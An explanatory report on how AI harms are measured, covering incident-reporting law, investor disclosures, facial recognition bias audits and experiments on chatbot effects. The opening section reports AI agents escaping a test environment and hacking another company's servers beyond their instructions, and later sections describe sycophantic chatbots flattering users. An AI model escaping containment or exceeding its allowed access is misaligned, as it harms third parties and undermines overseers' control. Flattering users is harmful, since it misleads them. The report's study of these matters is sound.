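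Under the OECD's definitions, the event is a hazard. The AI Incident Database would accept it as a near miss if its editors heard about it, but nobody involved has a legal duty under these rules to report it.

A 2026 case tested California's definition. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The agents got into real systems, which made this worse than a near miss, but no injuries were reported. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the event didn't meet the reporting threshold.

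Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If only the developer had to report, the alert would have come late even with a lower reporting threshold. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the state doesn't have to review their reports.

In August, OpenAI called for California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November, the state recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, but these recommendations are not yet law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced them, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

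### Lessons from aviation, railways and hospitals

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Wei and Heim warn that a reporting threshold can be too low as well as too high, because an agency that receives too many trivial reports may miss the important ones. But near misses are too common and informative to ignore. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

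Their main conclusion is that a reporting system should usually have one purpose. Some systems are meant to help an industry learn from mistakes, and others to hold companies responsible for harm. Doing both is hard because a pilot who expects a fine for admitting an error will probably keep quiet.

American aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. Pilots and other staff can report smaller problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million of these reports since 1975.

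Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar system, also run by NASA. AI developers might be just as reluctant to join a version for AI, since they compete fiercely and have been unwilling to share technical details about their models. Several of aviation's other voluntary schemes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

Anonymity involves a similar trade-off. Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons people don't report incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But investigators can't ask an anonymous person follow-up questions, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Wei and Heim found that when the law requires companies to report, the agency usually knows which company sent the report, even if the public doesn't.

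Wei and Heim suggest that compulsory reporting of severe harm needs voluntary channels alongside it, for near misses and for reports from people outside the company. A voluntary channel would suit the power grid incident, where the engineer knows most about what happened but only the developer might have a duty to report it in California. Wei and Heim didn't compare the costs and benefits of reporting systems, so their work is more useful for designing one than for deciding whether to have one.

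### Why compulsory records are still incomplete

American manufacturers of medical devices, including AI-based ones, must report certain malfunctions and injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimates that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the agency's central database to meet this requirement. The system therefore depends heavily on these companies, which can only report problems they know about.

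Errors made by AI could be especially likely to go unreported. Suppose AI software misses a small tumour on a scan, and so does the doctor relying on it. A year later another hospital finds the cancer. The patient may assume that it grew quickly, and the second hospital may not know that the first used AI. The manufacturer would then never hear about the error, and the database would have no record of it, although nobody had broken the reporting law.

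Companies can also exploit vague definitions. When the rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles over the problems the regulator had identified.

Data breach laws provide some evidence of how much the wording of a reporting requirement matters. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report them even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. The same study found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. A duty to report can therefore change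 how often harm occurs as well as how often companies report it, which makes incident counts from before and after a law takes effect harder to compare.

Reporting can be nearly complete when harms are easy to notice and several groups report them. A study of aircraft colliding with birds and other wildlife estimated that 91% of collisions were recorded in the aviation regulator's systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. An airline can notice damage to a plane much more easily than an employer can notice that an AI system wrongly rejected an applicant.

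### What companies tell their investors

U.S. securities law already requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose their material risks, including those from AI, in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to test whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later cause.

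Whether a company must disclose an AI risk depends partly on what the law treats as important. Under financial materiality, the American standard, a company discloses a risk if it matters to investors. Under impact materiality, it discloses risks to other people, even if they will never cost the company anything. A law that requires both applies double materiality. Suppose a listed company sells a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 300 applicants. Financial materiality would require it to disclose the risk only if lawsuits, fines or lost sales could matter to its investors, while the harm to applicants could be reason enough under impact materiality.

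Some economists argue that the distinction between harm to a company and harm to others matters little, because harming others eventually costs the company money. If they are right, serious AI harms should appear in company filings.

Allmendinger and colleagues had merged 9,001 incidents from the three public collections. Of these, 2,230 involved at least one company registered with the SEC as the provider or user of the system. For 1,901 of those, a company had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to find passages about AI risks. They sorted the passages and the incidents into the MIT Repository's 24 subdomains. They then looked for each incident's risk type in the filings in force when the incident began, and again in the next regular filing. For disclosure after the incident, they also counted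 any separate filing that reported the incident itself.

| Risk type disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents in November 2024 involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned of that type of risk in its filings, so the incident belongs in the first row. Changes to Google's search results also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. That incident belongs in the last row because Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in either filing.

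The comparison stops at the next filing, so a company that first warned of discrimination two years after an incident would still fall into the last row. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they describe that row as risk types that companies "never disclosed".

Disclosure differed most between kinds of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false outputs, unreliable software and security holes. They did so for only 2% of social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and concentration of power. The difference isn't just due to some companies disclosing more than others. Among the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds, the gap in disclosure before the incident was 52 percentage points, compared with 61 across all companies.

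The researchers also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, to simulate filings with no particular connection to the kind of harm. Companies had actually disclosed the risk type beforehand for 1% of social system harms, compared with an average of 29% after shuffling.

A plausible explanation is that social harms rarely cost companies much. A driver injured by faulty software can sue its maker, but a reader who gets worse news usually can't. However, the researchers couldn't observe the companies' costs, so some social harms may have been expensive without being disclosed. A missing disclosure also doesn't mean that a company broke the law, because an incident that would ruin a small firm may be immaterial to Alphabet.

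### What matching by risk type can show

A match means a company warned of the same general kind of harm, not that the warning was useful. Two language models checked 94 incidents in the first row of the table, and each judged that a passage in the filings described the harm in 89 of them. But almost half of these matches relied on general statements. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. A test that required specific warnings would have found fewer disclosures, so the 50% without a match is probably an underestimate.

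The contrast between 67% and 2% depends more on how the Repository's authors divided risks into categories. When the researchers matched incidents using the Repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 subdomains, the share of social system harms with a match rose from 2% to 42%, while the share for system failures stayed at 67%. The broader categories group damage to the news media with false information from chatbots, so a warning about an inaccurate chatbot would count as a match for the harm to the Turkish news outlets. The narrower match still seems fairer.

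Disclosure has also increased quickly. The share of incidents without a match fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though for social system harms it was still 96% from 2024 onwards. Companies don't seem to have responded mainly to their own incidents, since only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a risk type came within a year of such an incident at the same company. Many companies added warnings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. A new warning in a filing is therefore weak evidence that the company's systems have become more dangerous.

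The filings are even less useful as a record of incidents, because companies reported only 33 of the 1,901. The matched incidents are also unrepresentative, since private companies don't file these reports. OpenAI, which is private, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, often because nobody could name a company that provided or used the system.

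Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies should have to disclose harms to other people, or that regulators should make those harms expensive enough to matter to investors. They cite a study which found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which is some evidence that disclosure can help. Fines could work without any change to securities law. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and a company that risked losing that much would probably have to warn its investors. But a regulator can only fine a company for harm it can trace to that company, which is much easier for a mining accident than for a gradual loss of reliable news.

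## Audits of unequal performance between groups

If a hiring tool wrongly rejects women more often than men, the pattern may go unreported because each woman it rejects sees only her own result. An audit of performance disparities can reveal the pattern by running the tool on many cases where the auditor already knows the right answer, then comparing error rates for men and women. Many of the best-known audits test software that analyses faces, partly because it is much easier to be sure who is in a photograph than who would have been good at a job.

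### How an audit works

British police use facial recognition software to identify unknown people, such as a burglar caught on camera. It compares the picture with police photos of arrested people, gives each photo a similarity score, and returns those that score above a threshold. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an audit of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute.

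The auditors needed to know the correct result of each search and which group each person belonged to. They used photos of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, all of whom had stated their own ethnicity and gender. They then searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 custody photos. The database contained another photo of the same person in 3,513 searches, and any match was wrong in the 3,914 searches where it did not.

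A false negative occurs when the software misses somebody who is in the database, and a false positive when it returns a match for somebody who isn't. At a threshold of 0.8, the rates were:

| | Software returns a match | Software returns no match |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the database | 99.0% (correct) | 1.0% (false negative) |
| Person is not in the database | 2.7% (false positive) | 97.3% (correct) |

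Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more misses. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed 8.1% of the people it should have found. At 0.7 it missed only 0.2%, but it returned a wrong match in 32.6% of searches for people who weren't there.

The auditors then calculated the same rates for each group and their uncertainty. Each person supplied about ten photos, and someone with a lookalike in the database may cause several false matches, so the searches aren't independent. The overall false positive rate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.7% to 3.7%, and the intervals for single groups are wider.

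### The founding studies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photo. The 1,270 test photos showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries and were balanced by gender and skin type. All three programs did much worse on darker-skinned women. The highest error rate was 34.7% for this group and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

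A follow-up audit by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found similar disparities in Amazon's software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested an open-source program and programs from Amazon and Microsoft, and again found the lowest accuracy for African-American women. These results don't measure how often police software picks the wrong suspect, because guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising them.

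In a 2019 report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how the error rates of face recognition software differed between demographic groups, both when it compares two photos and when it searches a database. Algorithms with gaps in the first task usually had them in the second. But some developers supplied highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, and NIST's summary advised organisations to know their own algorithm. A general claim that face recognition is or isn't biased could therefore be wrong about the product a police force has bought.

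*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score in a program American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated the cost as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

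An auditor who checked the program's predictions against actual costs could easily have passed it. The disparity appeared when the researchers compared the scores with signs of illness. An audit's reliability therefore depends on the outcomes it treats as correct, and reliable ones are particularly hard to find in hiring. If an employer judges a tool by whether it picks the people whom managers later promoted, the audit will miss any prejudice in those promotions.

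An auditor can test a language model for bias without deciding whether an applicant is qualified, by giving the model the same CV twice and changing only the name. If the model consistently scores one version lower, the name must be the reason. But this test would miss a rule that marks down gaps in employment, which could reject far more mothers than fathers, because both versions of the CV have the same gap.

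### Face recognition results in 2025 and 2026

NIST now publishes a regularly updated comparison of algorithms. For database searches, it uses 858,098 visa-style photos and a database of 349,746 people photographed at borders, and divides them into eight groups by sex and region of birth. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples of how widely the results vary. With one algorithm, no group's false positive rate is more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. Elsewhere in the results, the rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women.

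The ratio is 200 for East Asian women and 19 for West African women, both relative to Eastern European women, partly because the groups differ in size. The database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of finding a lookalike. If false matches come mostly from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size changes the ratios to about 60 and 50. The raw ratios would be different in another database, so they are more useful for comparing algorithms than for predicting error rates in a particular police force's searches.

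The British audit also found large gaps, and they changed with the threshold:

| Group | People tested | Missed at 0.9 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 51 | 17.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 1.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 82 | 7.9% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
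| White men | 86 | 9.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. The rate was clearly higher for Black women, since their 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%. The ratio is much less certain, because the standard error for white people as a whole is as large as the rate itself. This suggests that one person caused all the false matches among white people. One more white person with a lookalike could have halved the ratio.

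At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it missed Black people more often than white people, and Asian people least often. Although a guilty person may benefit from being missed, this gap can still harm victims of crime.

Police had to choose between fewer false matches and more leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

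The government and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold police were using in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives the software's success rate at the police setting as above 99% when the person is in the database. In the audit, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, which suggests that police were using a threshold in that range, where the gaps in false positives are large.

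The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, within a certain range of thresholds, the replacement found everyone it should have and made no false matches in any group. If that result holds on ordinary police images, the replacement will remove most of the problem.

A finding of "no significant difference" between groups can be weak reassurance when it rests on few errors. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of people walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 50 on the product's own scale, 2.67% of Black women's walks set off a false alert, compared with none of white women's. At 55, there were only seven false alerts and the difference between groups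 was no longer statistically significant, so the laboratory classed the system as equitable at that setting.

Those seven alerts came from three people, and the published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them. That is too few cases to establish that the system is biased at 55 or to rule out a large disparity. The higher setting is safer because false alerts are rarer for everyone. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, the laboratory expects about one false alert for every 5,700 people who walk past.

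### When two measures of fairness conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica described COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, as biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had wrongly labelled more of the Black ones as high risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for either group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because three quantities determine the false positive rate:

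$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{detection rate}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group who would reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who would reoffend, and the detection rate is the share of future reoffenders whom the program flags. Suppose precision and detection are both 80% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 20%:

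| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A person in group A who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group, although the program is equally precise and equally good at detection in both groups. To reduce group A's false positive rate to 5%, the program could wrongly flag only 25 people. If it still detected 400 reoffenders, its precision in group A would rise to 94%, so a flagged person in group A would be more likely to reoffend than one in the other group. If precision stayed at 80%, the program could detect only 100 of the 500 reoffenders. Precision, detection rates and false positive rates can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates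 are equal or the predictions are perfect.

A gap in false positive rates is therefore not enough to show that a program has a fault that somebody could simply fix. The gap can still do harm even when precision is equal. If judges keep flagged people in jail, 100 people in group A are jailed needlessly, compared with 40 in group B. To attribute this harm to the program, we also need to know what judges would have decided without it. If they would have needlessly jailed 150 people in group A and 30 in group B, the program reduced the total and narrowed the gap.

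The base rates need checking too, because records usually show who was arrested again, and police may arrest people in one group more readily for the same behaviour. A 50% base rate could then partly reflect policing, much as health costs partly reflected access to doctors.

This argument is a poor defence of a biased face search, because some software can identify people almost perfectly from good photos, as the Idemia results show, whereas nobody can predict crime perfectly. Developers can also fix one possible cause of the bias. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that gaps in false positives arise when an algorithm gives systematically different similarity scores to different groups, which can happen if its training images included too few people from one of them.

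### From a false match to a wrongful arrest

In early 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that facial recognition software matched his photo with footage of the suspect. An officer compared the two and decided they were the same man, although Choudhury says the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for almost ten hours.

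The police force admitted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but said it was based on the officers' own visual assessment. Both could be true, since the officer would almost certainly never have looked at Choudhury's photo without the software, but the arrest still depended on the officer wrongly accepting the match. His photo was in the database only because police had already wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out.

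British police rely on a trained operator and then an investigator to review the matches, and both should look for other evidence. Suppose these checks reject 99% of false matches, whatever the person's group. With false positive rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, about one in 1,000 searches for Black women would then produce a wrongful lead, compared with one in 100,000 for white women. The checks would prevent nearly all the harm but leave the relative disparity unchanged. If officers found it harder to tell people of another ethnicity apart, the checks could widen it.

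The checks have failed in several American cases. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In Florida, Robert Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, and they used the facial recognition match as evidence against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

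A witness's identification may not be independent confirmation of a facial recognition match. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes cases in which police put the software's match in a photo lineup with people who looked less like the suspect. The witness then picked the match, as would be expected, since the software had chosen that person for looking like the suspect. Lineups of this kind led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

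How much a false match harms someone depends largely on what police and courts do next. Choudhury was held for a night, but TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that a Tennessee grandmother spent about six months in jail.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man arrested over a false face recognition match to sue the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The lawsuit claims that the detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, which suggests that such a policy doesn't guarantee a proper investigation.

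Nobody knows how many such arrests there have been. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in the United States by March 2026. In June, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* called Dillon the fifteenth victim. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) attributes the uncertainty to limited disclosure requirements. Most of the known victims are Black, though Dillon is white. This racial disparity fits the test results, but it could also reflect whose photos are in police databases and whom police search for.

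In the British audit, the National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match if police submitted pictures in proportion to the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of these false matches but about 1% of arrests, while white men would make up 29% of the false matches and 69% of arrests. A search for a Black woman is far more likely to return a false match, but more white men would be wrongly matched because police search for them much more often.

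### Objections to the audits

Laboratory tests on good photos may not predict what happens with grainy footage, but they are a better guide to gaps in false positives than to gaps in misses. NIST finds that misses depend strongly on image quality, while false positives occur even with pristine images, mainly because faces resemble each other. In the audit of live cameras, the success rate at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and day, a slightly wider range than between demographic groups.

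A laboratory test can also understate false positive rates if its database is too small. The police database holds about 19 million photos, roughly 100 times as many as in the British test, so a search has many more chances of finding a lookalike. At the same threshold, false positive rates in police searches are probably much higher than those in the table.

British police were still using an old version of Cognitec's facial recognition software, so the audit measured the risk to the people they were searching for. Developers object that audits go out of date, and later versions may be less biased. According to *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec told Biometric Update that those versions had significantly reduced the bias.

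Group labels are another weakness of these audits. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as Britain and the United States. Its "West African" results may not describe Black Americans well. Gender Shades used skin type, and the British audits asked people for their own ethnicity, so the three studies would be measuring different things even if they found similar gaps.

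Collecting better labels means holding sensitive data about people's faces and ethnicity. The British auditors dealt with this by testing only people who had agreed to take part, which limited them to a small sample, and the police kept names separately from the test data. NIST can run tests on photos of hundreds of thousands of people because it uses existing government photos, but it has to use the labels that came with them.

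Small samples are a particular problem when auditors measure performance for combined groups, such as Black women. At a threshold of 0.8, the British false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. *Intersectionality Goes Analytical* (2022) cites Buolamwini's view that auditors should, at a minimum, report accuracy for combined groups. But dividing the British sample by gender, three ethnicities and four age bands would create 24 groups of about 16 people each, and most of their error rates would be too uncertain to be useful. Recruiting more people from the groups with the most errors would help more than dividing the same sample further.

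### The data an audit needs

An audit needs correct answers to check results against, reliable group labels, and the same system version and threshold that people use in practice. It also needs a large sample when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that a group's false positive rate is below one in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 independent searches with no false positives. Ten photos each of 300 people would not be enough, because searches using photos of the same person are not independent.

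Measuring the harm requires the numbers of searches, matches accepted by officers, resulting arrests and innocent people arrested, each broken down by group. Police forces rarely publish these figures. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Choudhury's case became public a few months later. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the police inspectorate will examine whether there have been other such cases.

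## Experiments and usage data on how AI changes behaviour

An audit can measure how often a hiring tool rejects the wrong people, but not how the tool affects the recruiters who use it. After two years of accepting its scores, they might have become worse at judging CVs themselves. Other AI systems might make people lonelier, or more stubborn in arguments. Incident records mostly miss gradual changes like these, so researchers have to estimate directly what would have happened without the AI.

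### Estimating the counterfactual

If an employer with 200 recruiters wants to know whether an AI tool is eroding their judgement, the most reliable method is to have 100 of them, chosen at random, use it for a year and then test all 200 without it. The recruiters who never had the tool show what would probably have happened to the others without it. This assumes that random selection made the two groups similar and that similar people drop out of each. The result also depends on whether the second group spent the year reading CVs themselves or using a rival tool.

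If everybody already has the tool, the employer could compare test results from before and after it arrived. This assumes that nothing else, such as the workload, changed at the same time.

The employer could also search the recruiters' exchanges with the tool for signs of dependence, such as "just tell me who to reject". Records like these can cover millions of real interactions, but they have no comparison group, so the analyst has to guess what each recruiter would have done without the tool.

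### Flattery and quarrels

Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and praise them more than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes people less willing to make up after an argument. In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also half a point, or about 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

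In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma and read a single reply. Flattering replies reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. The effect was smaller when the conflict was real, and it may be smaller still in ordinary life, where friends and the other person also influence what people do. The researchers measured intentions and what people wrote to the other person, so the results don't show how many real apologies flattery prevented.

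Cheng and colleagues also compared flattery with criticism. They left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some or all of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in an experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism explains part of the earlier finding.

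Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models sided with the user in 51% of disputes where members of an online forum had ruled against the person asking. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers selected disputes with that verdict. A friend may be the best comparison for judging harm, since forum members are strangers and a close friend might also have sided with the user quite often.

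Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. By the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs replication. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

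### Loneliness and attachment

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the chatbot's mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

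The second result is a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomised the kind of conversation but let people decide how much to talk, so heavy use may cause loneliness or result from it. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults every three months for a year, according to 404 Media. Hedrih (2026) reports their finding that loneliness led people to use chatbots and that chatbot use may have made them lonelier later. Knowing which came first helps, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Someone whose marriage is ending might start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel lonelier in June, even if the chatbot made no difference.

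Two smaller trials included people who didn't use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With only 183 participants, about 90 in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

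In the other trial, 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Whether the chatbot is harmful depends on what it replaces. A student loses something if they would otherwise have texted a classmate, but probably not if they would have watched television.

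*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied attachment directly. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of one model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

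At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to four points. Over the month, people were about six points sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, and this sadness rose in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Sadness at the end isn't necessarily a harm, since people can also miss a television series. The finding is more worrying if attachment keeps people coming back to something that no longer does much for them, but a four-week trial is too short to tell.

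### Do doctors lose their skills?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

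Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything and had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

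The results with the AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. A randomised trial had found that this device raises detection by about 20%. If the patients were similar and doctors had become worse only at working without the AI, detection with it on should have been around 34%. It was 25.3%, below the rate before the system was introduced. Doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI on, but a change in patients or workload would explain the low rates both with and without it.

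Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so the rates for the two countries aren't directly comparable:

| | Before AI | AI on | AI off, after exposure |
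|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using the AI, and neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the ratio was 0.69. The Norwegian data therefore fit poorly with a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is possible.

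Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The inexperienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss.

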